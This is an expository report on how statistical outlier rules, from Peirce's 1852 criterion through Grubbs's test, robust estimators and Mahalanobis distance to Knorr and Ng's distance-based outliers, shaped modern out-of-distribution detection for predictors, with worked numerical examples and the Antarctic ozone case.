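# Inliers and outliers relative to training data: how outlier detection came to define out-of-distribution inputs

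## What it means for an input to resemble the training data

A predictor is a model fitted to training examples that returns an output, such as a class or a number, for each new input. A hospital might fit one to the records of ten thousand past patients, each containing measurements and the doctors' diagnosis, and then use it on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Only some of the new patients will resemble people in the records. A data point is an inlier if it is representative of a reference set according to a stated rule, and an outlier otherwise. An outlier can be in the reference set or come from later data.

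Scientists used rules for identifying outliers in the nineteenth century to throw out suspect measurements. Machine-learning researchers now use related rules to decide when a predictor has received an input it should not handle, a task they have called out-of-distribution detection since about 2017. Whether the predictor gets an outlier wrong is a separate, harder question. The answer depends partly on what "unrepresentative" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

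### An average over one distribution

Learning theory usually assumes that each training pair (an input $x$ and its correct label $y$) is drawn independently from one probability distribution $P$. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) also adopts this setting. Later inputs are supposed to come from the same $P$, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. This assumption is easily broken, as when a model trained to tell praise from complaint in English restaurant reviews is given a review in Hungarian, an example from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research group.

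Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss, the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the right answer is $y$. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the predictor $f$ is its average loss over $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly because $P$ is unknown, but examples held back from training give an estimate.

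A low average error guarantees little for any one patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's drop in blood pressure, with ranges that are right 95% of the time. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the 95% would still hold. Earlier proofs, restated in the paper, show that guaranteeing 95% at every individual input, whatever $P$ may be, would require ranges of infinite expected length where inputs vary continuously. Requiring 95% only within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients hardly helps. The paper proves that no method can do this essentially better than giving everybody 99.5% ranges, which are usually far too wide to be useful.

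### The extra term when inputs come from elsewhere

So much for inputs that do come from $P$. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from some other distribution $Q$; its opposite is in-distribution (ID). Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the inputs met in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk in use as the training risk plus a price for the change:

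$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

A little algebra shows what the price consists of. Write $p(x)$ for the density of $P$, the amount of probability per unit of space near $x$, and $q(x)$ for that of $Q$. Let $r_P(x)$ be the expected loss at the input $x$ when labels follow $P$, and $r_Q(x)$ the same when they follow $Q$. Each risk is then an integral of density times expected loss, and subtracting one from the other gives

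$$\Delta_{P\to Q}(f) = \int (q(x)-p(x))\,r_P(x)\,dx \;+\; \int q(x)\,(r_Q(x)-r_P(x))\,dx$$

The first integral is the added error from a different mix of inputs, and the second is the added error from a change in the correct answers.

Suppose a predictor errs on 1% of patients over 25 and 40% of younger ones, and 2% of the training population is young. Its risk is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 1.8%. At a student clinic where half the patients are young, the risk rises to 20.5%, even though no patient's correct diagnosis has changed and every patient is of a kind found in the training data. A change in the mix of patients can also lower the risk, which would be 1% at a clinic with only older patients.

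*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) addresses how bad the first integral can get with a quantity called the weight ratio, the smallest value of $P(E)/Q(E)$ over all events $E$ that have at least some minimum probability under $Q$. In the student clinic, the weight ratio is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04. For a predictor that fits every training label, the paper's theorem still guarantees a low error rate under $Q$, but the required training set grows roughly in proportion to one over the weight ratio, which here makes it about 25 times larger.

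When the ratio is zero, the guarantee disappears, and Zhao proves that no other guarantee can replace it without further assumptions. Suppose a set of inputs $A$ has zero probability under $P$ but positive probability under $Q$, and two ways of assigning yes-or-no labels agree outside $A$ and disagree everywhere inside it. The training data look the same under both labelings, so any learner produces the same predictor. Each prediction it makes on $A$ is wrong under one of the labelings, so its error rate on inputs from $Q$ must be at least $Q(A)/2$ under at least one of them.

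Some inputs from outside the training region give little reason for distrust. Aaronson and colleagues describe a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all happen to have a red top-left pixel. A photograph with a yellow one lies where $P$ has zero probability, yet hardly anyone would expect a practical system to fail on it. The training data do not rule failure out, since "cat or dog, but swap them if the pixel is yellow" also fits them perfectly, but a preference for rules that depend on few features favors the ordinary rule. If $P$ and $Q$ match on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use, their theorem extends the training guarantee to $Q$, however much the two distributions differ on other features. However, someone has to know which features those are, and a test of whether the whole image is unusual does not reveal them.

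### Four meanings of "unrepresentative"

Most literally, an outlier is a point far from the other points. It can also be defined as a point where the data has low density. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the set of anomalies as $\{x : p(x) \le \tau\}$, the points where the density of normal data is at or below some small number $\tau$.

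A stricter meaning reserves the word for points outside the support of $P$, the region where $P$ has any mass. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses this meaning. Nobody can observe the support directly from a finite sample, so people approximate it, and their approximations differ. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) contrasts density estimates with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. If the training points form a ring, its empty centre is inside the hull but has almost no density.

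In the last meaning, a point differs from the training data if a different process produced it. The statistician Douglas Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier and the modern term "out-of-distribution" are both based on this meaning.

A blood test shows how these can differ. Suppose readings average 100 in ordinary patients, with a standard deviation of 10, and the test's scale stops at 300. One patient in a thousand has an inherited condition that puts the reading around 200, with the same spread. The ten thousand training records include about ten such people. Elsewhere, a miscalibrated machine adds 15 to every reading, so a patient whose true value is 90 is recorded as 105. A clerk types 1,050 instead of 105.

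| Reading | Far from most readings | Low density under P | Outside the support of P | Different process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, rare condition | yes | yes | no | no |
| 105, miscalibrated machine | no | no | no | yes |
| 1,050, typing error | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The typing error is an outlier by every definition. The patient with the rare condition is an outlier by density, which is about 880 times lower there than at 105, but is still in-distribution because $P$ includes such patients. The distance rule can give either answer for this patient, because the nearest training record may be only a point or two away while the fiftieth nearest is far off. RBC Borealis calls such rare cases "not technically OOD". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) likewise note that a point in a low-density region need not mean that any shift has occurred. Their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods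 Answer the Wrong Questions*, argues that most current detectors test for something other than a change of distribution.

The record from the faulty machine is the reverse case, in that it looks ordinary but is out-of-distribution. It may also be the dangerous one, because if the predictor recommends treatment below 92, this patient will not get the treatment they needed.

Official statisticians use "inlier" to mean a wrong value in the interior of a distribution, such as a temperature reported in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Winkler uses the word this way in *Problems with Inliers*, written at the US Census Bureau, as does Eurostat's *Glossary:Outlier* (2021). This report uses it more broadly, for any point that some rule judges representative, with no suggestion of error. Winkler's remedy for hidden errors is to bring in another variable, which often makes them outliers. For example,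 if a patient's last reading was 91 and readings normally move by about 3 between visits, a jump of 14 stands out. Whether a point is an outlier therefore depends on the variables somebody chose to record as well as on the reference set.

Ruff and colleagues use cats to illustrate the terms. If normal data are cats, then in one common usage a dog is an anomaly because it comes from another distribution, a LaPerm is an outlier because it is a rare breed, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. This is sensible for a review of methods, but it means a low-density flag alone is not enough to determine whether an input comes from another distribution, like the dog, or is a rare case from the same one, like the LaPerm.

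### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Researchers group shifts by how they affect the labels. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of animals is given cartoons of the same animals. In semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane. A classifier that must pick a known class will get every input from a new class wrong, so if 5% of the inputs it receives are from new classes, they account for five percentage points of its error rate.

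Yang and colleagues expect a good classifier to keep working under covariate shift and to reject inputs with semantic shift. They allow exceptions for uses that require caution, such as medical imaging, where it may be right to reject any input that deviates from the training data.

The terms are less settled than they look. In formal work, covariate shift means that $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed while the inputs change. The formal and informal meanings agree for cartoons of cats but not for the miscalibrated machine. The patient's correct diagnosis has not changed, but a recorded 105 now means something different than it did in training, so the effect appears in the second integral above. Zhao would call this concept shift, and uses "semantic shift" for something else, a change in some hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism.

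### From a score to a detector

An outlier score ranks inputs by how unusual they are compared with a reference set. Adding a threshold turns the score into a detector, which flags any input whose score is beyond the threshold. The reference set can already include the outliers the detector is meant to find. In novelty detection, the reference set is assumed to contain only normal examples, and the detector compares new inputs with them.

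Researchers evaluate a detector on test inputs that they know to be ID or OOD. Suppose six ID inputs receive the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and four OOD inputs receive 5, 7, 9 and 10. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags.

| Flag scores of at least | OOD flagged | True positive rate | ID flagged | False positive rate |
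|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 6 of 6 | 100% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is easier to calculate as the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, connects this probability to the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Here, the OOD input with a score of 5 scores higher than four of the ID inputs, the one with a score of 7 scores higher than five, and the other two score higher than all six. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. A tie would count as half. Chance gives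 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it gives no information about where to put the threshold or how common outliers will be in use. At a threshold of 7, this detector catches three quarters of outliers. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, it also raises more than 200 false alarms for each outlier it catches.

Another common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at a threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues in their account of anomaly detection, count normal inputs as the positives. Swapping which class is positive changes FPR@95 but not the AUROC. With OOD inputs as positives, the detector above must flag all four, and it wrongly flags two of the six ID inputs, or 33%. With ID inputs as positives, it must accept all six, and it wrongly accepts two of the four OOD inputs, or 50%.

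A detector that relies on a single score will also miss some changes in distribution, whatever its threshold. Suppose the score for the blood test is the distance from 100, and a fault turns every low reading into an equally high one, so that 85 becomes 115. The readings now follow a very different distribution, but the fault leaves every score unchanged, so the detector flags them no more often than it flags normal readings. Jaziri and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues, prove that for essentially any score that gives different inputs the same value, there are other distributions that the score can't distinguish from the original.

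The AUROC also does not depend on the predictor's answers. Suppose that, on the same ten inputs, the predictor was wrong on those scored 2, 6 and 9 and right on the other seven. The same counting can measure how well the score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The wrong prediction has the higher score in 11 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

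## 1852 to 1994: outliers within one sample

The early outlier rules were for deciding which measurements to average, and no predictor was involved. An astronomer who had measured the same quantity fifteen times, and found one or two results far from the rest, had to decide whether to leave them in the average. Discarding them by eye invited the suspicion that the astronomer had kept only the convenient results, so people looked for a rule.

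The ten readings 10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 10, 11, 9, 50 and 52 are enough to compare most of these rules. Several respectable methods miss the last two, which almost anyone would pick out as outliers. The mean is 18.4 and the standard deviation (dividing by $n-1$) is 17.2, so 52 is only 1.95 standard deviations above the mean and 50 only 1.84.

### Peirce, Chauvenet and Grubbs

In 1852 Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician and astronomer at Harvard, published a criterion for rejecting doubtful observations. It compares two probabilities. The first is the probability of all the errors under the normal curve, assuming every observation is ordinary. The second assumes that a few observations are abnormal. Removing them leaves smaller, more probable errors, but Peirce multiplies the probability of those errors by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. The criterion rejects the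 suspect observations if the second probability is larger.

*Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) tabulates the limits. For ten observations and one suspect, the limit is 1.878 standard deviations from the mean, so the criterion rejects 52. For two suspects, the limit drops to 1.570, still measured with the original mean and standard deviation, and the criterion also rejects 50. For three, the limit is 1.380, and it rejects nothing more because every other reading is within 0.55 standard deviations of the mean.

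William Chauvenet's rule of 1863 is simpler. It rejects an observation if the probability of a deviation at least that large is below $1/(2n)$, which means a sample of $n$ would contain, on average, less than half of one such observation. With ten observations the limit is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule narrowly keeps 52. Ross found the same disagreement between the two criteria in ten pressure readings and recommends Peirce's as more rigorous. Chauvenet also thought Peirce's was better.

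Most early rules assumed a known standard deviation. In practice, people estimated it from the sample they were testing, including the suspected outliers, which made the stated probabilities wrong. William Thompson solved this in 1935 by deriving the exact distribution of a deviation divided by the standard deviation of the same sample. Frank Grubbs, who worked at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, concentrated on the largest deviation. His 1950 paper, *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*, includes tables for the extreme deviation in normal samples of up to 25 observations.

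NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the test in its two-sided form. The statistic is

$$G = \frac{\max_i |x_i - \bar{x}|}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean and $s$ the standard deviation. The test rejects the most extreme observation if

$$G > \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{n-2+t^2}}$$

Here $t$ is the value that a Student's $t$ variable with $n-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2n)$, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of rejecting a reading from a clean sample. With $\alpha$ at 5% and ten readings, $t$ is 3.83 and the limit is 2.29. The reading of 52 stays in the sample because its value of 1.95 is below the limit.

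*Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) is a later guide to using such tests. Its tables imply that the limits of Peirce and Chauvenet would each remove at least one value from more than a fifth of clean samples of ten. In one worked example, the highest of ten breaking strengths of copper wire is 596 pounds. It lies 2.39 standard deviations above the mean, so Grubbs's test rejects it. A quicker test by Dixon, which compares the gap below the top value with most of the range, narrowly retains it. Grubbs recommends trusting his own test over Dixon's here, but puts physical causes ahead of any statistic. If the experimenter knows that a measurement went wrong, it should be discarded "whether or not it agrees with the rest of the data".

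### Looking odd and coming from elsewhere

Grubbs defined an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. *Outlier Detection* (Ben-Gal, 2005), which surveys many of the methods in this section, credits those words to Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis. But Barnett and Lewis, whose textbook reached its third edition in 1994, wrote that an outlier "appears to be inconsistent with the remainder of that set of data". For Hawkins (1980), an outlier matters because it deviates enough "to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism".

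Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, imagine twenty measurements, of which nineteen lie between 7.36 and 7.92 and one is 17.64. An investigation finds that someone set the instrument wrongly for four of them, including the 17.64. The sample has one outlier under the definitions of Hawkins and of Barnett and Lewis, because the other three errors look normal, but it has four under a definition by Beckman and Cook that includes anything from outside the target distribution.

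Statisticians often call observations of the latter kind contaminants. They can look ordinary, like the readings from the miscalibrated blood-test machine, and a cut-off can miss many of them even when they are widely spread. If good data have a standard deviation of 1 and contaminants have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off 3 units from the mean catches only 55% of the contaminants.

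### Why the cut-off moves with the sample size

Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, made position the whole definition. They start from a model of the good observations and mark off a region where such observations rarely fall. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the $\alpha$-outlier region is

$$\text{out}(\alpha,\mu,\sigma^2) = \{x : |x-\mu| > z_{1-\alpha/2}\,\sigma\}$$

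where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the region begins 1.96 standard deviations from the mean.

That is reasonable for one observation but not for a whole sample, because each good observation has a 5% chance of landing in the region. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/n$. The chance that at least one of $n$ events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the risk for the sample is at most $n \times \alpha/n = \alpha$. If the observations are independent, using $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$ instead makes the risk exactly $\alpha$, though the two levels are nearly the same (0.00512 and 0.005 for ten observations).

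| Observations in a clean sample | Chance that at least one lies beyond 1.96 | Bonferroni cut-off for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.81 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.48 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4.06 |

These figures assume that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are known. Grubbs's limit for ten readings is lower, at 2.29, because an extreme reading inflates the standard deviation that the test divides by.

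A reading 3.2 standard deviations from the mean is therefore an outlier in a sample of ten and an inlier in a sample of a hundred. This dependence on sample size makes sense when cleaning a sample, where the aim is to limit how often good data get thrown away. It is less suitable for judging whether a predictor will handle that reading correctly, which doesn't depend on how many other readings arrived in the same batch.

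### How two outliers hide each other

Grubbs's test missed 52 because an extreme value increases the standard deviation $s$ as well as its own distance from the mean. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show that the ratio of that distance to $s$ can never exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.85 for ten observations. The popular rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean therefore cannot flag anything in a sample of ten.

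A second outlier lowers the ceiling further. Put $k$ of the $n$ observations at one distant point and the rest at another. However far apart the points are, each of the $k$ lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

standard deviations from the mean. For two in ten this is 1.90. Someone could change 50 and 52 to a million each and Grubbs's test would still keep both.

In *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection*, Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936) showed that sample size limits how many observations Thompson's criterion can reject. When it is set to wrongly reject one observation per ten clean samples, it can reject two observations only if the sample has at least 11, three only if it has at least 22, and four only if it has at least 32. In small enough samples, two extreme values close together can prevent it from rejecting either.

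With 52 removed, the remaining nine readings have a mean of 14.7 and a standard deviation of 13.3. The reading of 50 is now 2.66 standard deviations from the mean, beyond the limit of 2.22 for nine readings. Removing 50 instead would likewise put 52 beyond the limit. The failure to detect an outlier because another is present is called masking.

The order of testing therefore matters. A single-step procedure calculates its limits once and judges every observation against them. A sequential procedure tests observations one at a time, working either inward or outward. Inward testing starts with the most extreme observation and stops if that one passes. Here 52 passes, so the procedure never tests 2.66.

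Outward testing removes all the suspected outliers before judging any of them. The version NIST describes, the generalized extreme studentized deviate test, starts with a maximum number of outliers, say three. It scores and removes the most extreme reading, recalculates, and repeats. The scores are 1.95 for 52, 2.66 for 50 and 1.69 for 12, and the corresponding limits are 2.29, 2.22 and 2.13. The last score above its limit is the one for 50, so the test declares both 50 and 52 outliers, even though 52 scored below its own limit. The limits are approximate, and Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius (2020), in *Multiple Outlier Detection Tests for Parametric Models*, found that the actual rate of false rejection can differ from the intended one unless the sample is large.

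Another approach tests several suspected outliers as a block. Grubbs divides the sum of squared deviations without the two highest values by the sum with them. For the ten readings, the ratio is 7.5/2,666, or 0.003, which is below the 5% critical value of 0.23, so both values are rejected. But the analyst has to choose the size of the block. With a block of three, the ratio is even smaller, and the good reading of 12 is rejected too. Flagging a good observation because of the outliers around it is called swamping. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius simulated samples of 100 that contained one distant outlier, and a method that allowed for up to five outliers flagged about four good observations along with the real one.

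The same problem occurs in real data. In 1846 a Lieutenant Herndon made fifteen measurements of Venus, which Peirce and many later writers used. The two extreme residuals are −1.40 and 1.01. Grubbs rejects −1.40 and keeps 1.01 when he tests them one at a time. A joint test rejects both, and Grubbs leans toward the joint test. Pearson and Chandra Sekar wrote that a statistician who doesn't know what kind of outliers to expect is like a carpenter called to an unknown job with only one tool.

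### Estimates that outliers cannot drag away

The alternative is to measure distance with statistics that a few bad readings can barely change. The median of the ten readings is 10.5, and their distances from it are 0.5 five times, 1.5 three times, 39.5 and 41.5. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 1.0. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The reading of 52 then scores 41.5/1.4826, or about 28, while 50 scores about 27 and 12 scores 1.0. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging anything above 3.5.

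Iglewicz and Hoaglin define an estimate's breakdown point as the largest share of the data that can be replaced with arbitrary values without sending the estimate to infinity. For the mean and standard deviation it is zero, because a single extreme value can make either one arbitrarily large. For the median of ten readings it is 40%, and it approaches 50% as samples grow. Once half the data are bad, it is impossible to tell from the values alone which half is good.

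A rule with a high breakdown point can still fail in other ways. If six of the ten readings were exactly 10, the MAD would be zero and every other reading would be infinitely many MADs from the median. John Tukey's boxplot, another resistant method, flags values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. It easily catches 50 and 52, but its cut-off doesn't depend on the sample size. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that it flags at least one value in 20% of clean normal samples of ten and 52% of clean normal samples of a hundred, so they treat a flag as a prompt to investigate. Davies and Gather found that robust estimates and outward testing can both reach the highest possible breakdown point, but that robust methods do better in the worst case.

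All these methods compare each value with the majority, so a score of 28 could reflect either a typing error or a rare but real condition. If two of the ten patients share such a condition, deleting their records would remove the only examples a predictor could learn from about it.

### Distance when variables move together

With several variables there is a more basic difficulty, which Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, point out: multivariate data have no natural order, so it is unclear what "most extreme" means. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, supplies an order. For a point $x$, a vector of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances and covariances of the variables, it is

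$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

With one variable this is just $|x-\mu|/\sigma$.

The formula comes from a change of variables. Find combinations of the variables that are uncorrelated, divide each by its own standard deviation, and measure ordinary distance. Suppose two variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and take the scaled sum $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the scaled difference $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The variance of $u$ is $(1+1+2\rho)/2 = 1+\rho$, the variance of $v$ is $1-\rho$, and their covariance is zero. So

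$$D^2 = \frac{u^2}{1+\rho} + \frac{v^2}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose the variables are two blood readings, in standard units, taken from the same patient a few minutes apart, with a correlation of 0.9. One patient has readings of (1.5, 1.5) and another has (1.5, −1.5). Each number is unremarkable by itself, and both points are 2.12 from the mean in ordinary distance. For (1.5, 1.5), $u^2$ is 4.5 and $v$ is 0, so $D$ is $\sqrt{4.5/1.9}$, or 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), $u$ is 0 and $v^2$ is 4.5, so $D$ is $\sqrt{4.5/0.1}$, or 6.7. The second patient's $D$ is larger because two readings that usually agree are on opposite sides of the mean.

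For normal data the density is proportional to $e^{-D^2/2}$, so points at equal Mahalanobis distance have equal density, and the density at (1.5, 1.5) is about 1.8 billion times that at (1.5, −1.5). The cut-off must also increase with the number of variables, because the average of $D^2$ equals that number. A typical point in 100 variables therefore lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre. Researchers later applied this distance to the internal features of neural networks, which can number in the hundreds or thousands.

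Masking also occurs when $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimated from a contaminated sample. A small cluster of outliers pulls the mean toward itself and stretches the covariance matrix in its own direction, so its distance looks ordinary. The same upper limit of $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ applies in any number of dimensions.

Peter Rousseeuw proposed two robust replacements in 1985. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) looks for the subset of the data, usually just over half the points, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the squared volume of the cloud of points, so this subset is the most compact majority. Its mean and rescaled covariance then go into the distance formula. The minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE) looks for the smallest ellipsoid that encloses about half the points and uses its centre and shape. Both methods can withstand contamination of nearly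 half the sample. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 points from 100, so checking every subset is impractical and programs search for a good approximation instead.

Robust distances can also flag too many points as outliers. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009) report a complaint by Cook and Hawkins that one such procedure finds "outliers everywhere", with a false-alarm rate that may be far above the nominal 1% or 5%.

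### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. According to a story that appears in textbooks, NASA's software had thrown out the low readings as errors, and nobody there knew until they went back to the archive after Farman's paper.

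*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters, gives a different account. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. To convert this into an amount of ozone, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt puts the lower limit at 180 units in *What did NASA know?* (2017).

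Processing ran months behind, and the readings for October 1983 did not go through until the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team then noticed the mass of flags within hours and analysed the problem within days. They suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out. They compared its readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone, about twice what the satellite had found. The ground readings were wrong, apparently because of an operator's mistake. Correct data arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite's readings, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

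Farman gave a less kind account in an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He said the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the December summary, which predates Farman's paper by five months, supports their main point that NASA had kept the data and knew about the anomaly before anyone published it.

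The range of 200 to 650 units reflected what scientists expected from earlier balloon and ground measurements. The correct satellite readings fell outside it and were therefore outliers, while the mistaken South Pole readings fell inside it and were inliers. The flag did correctly mark a limit of the software, which had no profile for so little ozone, so the team extrapolated new profiles from those at 200 and 250 units. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps were close to those NASA later produced with correct profiles.

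## 1998 to 2012: data mining and Ben-Gal's survey

In the late 1990s database researchers took up outliers in records of card payments, phone calls and sports statistics. There were far too many records to inspect by hand, and each often had several variables. An astronomer wanted to remove outliers to get a better average, but a credit-card company wants to find them, because a thief's purchases rarely resemble the card owner's. *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* quotes the saying "One person's noise is another person's signal" to make this point (Knorr and Ng, 1998).

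### Why the older tests did not fit

By 1998, statisticians had more than a hundred outlier tests. Knorr and Ng objected that almost all of them handle only one variable and that all assume the data follow a known distribution. An analyst with fifty columns whose distributions are unknown would have to find a distribution for each one before testing anything, and would still miss records that are unusual only in their combination of values.

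One existing method, peeling, does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. It finds the convex hull of the data, gives the points on it a depth of 1, removes them and repeats the process on the remaining points, so outliers should be in the shallow layers. But finding the hull of $N$ points with $k$ variables can take on the order of $N^{k/2}$ steps, or $10^{18}$ for a million records with six variables, and in practice programs could handle only two variables. Peeling also assumes that outliers lie at the edge, so it removes an outlier in the empty centre of a ring last.

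Extra variables also make distances less informative. In the conference tutorial *Outlier Detection Techniques*, Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek (2010) point out that the Mahalanobis distances of all points become more alike as variables are added. For normally distributed data with 100 variables, the typical distance is about 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly every point is far from the centre and at a similar distance.

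### Ben-Gal's map of the methods

Ben-Gal's 2005 survey is a chapter in a data-mining handbook. It divides outlier detection methods by whether they handle one variable or several, and by whether they are parametric. A parametric method assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and estimates its parameters from the data. Non-parametric methods assume no such family, and the chapter sorts them into distance-based, clustering and spatial methods.

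Ben-Gal also warns that an exact definition of an outlier often depends on "hidden assumptions" about the data and the detection method. Methods that do not assume a normal distribution still rely on such assumptions.

| Kind of method | What it treats as an outlier | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | A point where the fitted distribution rarely puts one | The distribution has the right shape |
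| Distance-based | A point with few others nearby | One idea of "nearby" suits all the data |
| Clustering | A member of a very small group | Ordinary points form large groups |
| Spatial | A value unlike those at neighbouring places | Neighbouring places have similar values |

The 1949 court case Hadlum v. Hadlum shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Mrs Hadlum gave birth 349 days after her husband left for military service, and an average pregnancy lasts 280 days. Kriegel and colleagues compared the figure with 13,634 recorded pregnancies, among which it is an extreme outlier. Mr Hadlum argued that the pregnancy had begun after he left, in which case it lasted fewer than 349 days and its length could have been ordinary.

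Ben-Gal also covers statistical process control, which factories use to check measurements as they arrive. Successive measurements are often correlated, so a common approach is to fit a model that predicts each one from those before it, then test the prediction errors for outliers. This defines an outlier as a measurement the model predicted badly. The test requires the true value, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a model to predict a diagnosis.

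The chapter's formula for the Mahalanobis distance is correct except for a misprint, an extra summation sign. As printed, the formula adds up the squared distances of all $n$ points before taking the square root. With $p$ variables, that sum always equals $(n-1)p$, so every point gets the same distance. For example, the printed formula gives a distance of 3 for each of the ten readings on which Grubbs's test missed 50 and 52.

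The chapter cites Penny and Jolliffe (2001), who compared six multivariate methods on simulated data and found that none beat all the others. They recommended running several methods, and Ben-Gal agrees.

### Counting the neighbours within a fixed distance

Knorr and Ng call a record a DB($p$, $D$)-outlier if at least a fraction $p$ of the records lie farther than $D$ from it. The analyst chooses both numbers. If $p$ is 0.998 and there are a thousand records, an outlier can have at most one other record within $D$.

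The definition can reproduce some older rules. For a normal distribution, setting $p$ to 0.9988 and $D$ to 0.13 standard deviations flags the same points as the rule of three standard deviations from the mean. A band extending 0.13 standard deviations on either side of that cut-off holds about 0.12% of the distribution, and bands farther out hold less. The definition also works when the distribution is unknown, as long as there is a way to measure the distance between two records.

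Comparing every pair among a million records requires computing about 500 billion distances. For two variables, Knorr and Ng avoid most of them by laying a grid over the data, with squares whose sides are $D/(2\sqrt{2})$. Two points in the same square are at most $D/2$ apart, and two points in touching squares are at most $D$ apart. Let $M$ be the largest number of points an outlier may have within $D$. If a square and the eight around it hold more than $M$ points, nothing in that square can be an outlier, so the program computes no distances for it. If the square and everything up to three squares away hold no more than $M$ points, every point in the square is an outlier. The running time grows in proportion to the number of records but exponentially with the number of variables, so the grid is the fastest method only for up to four variables.

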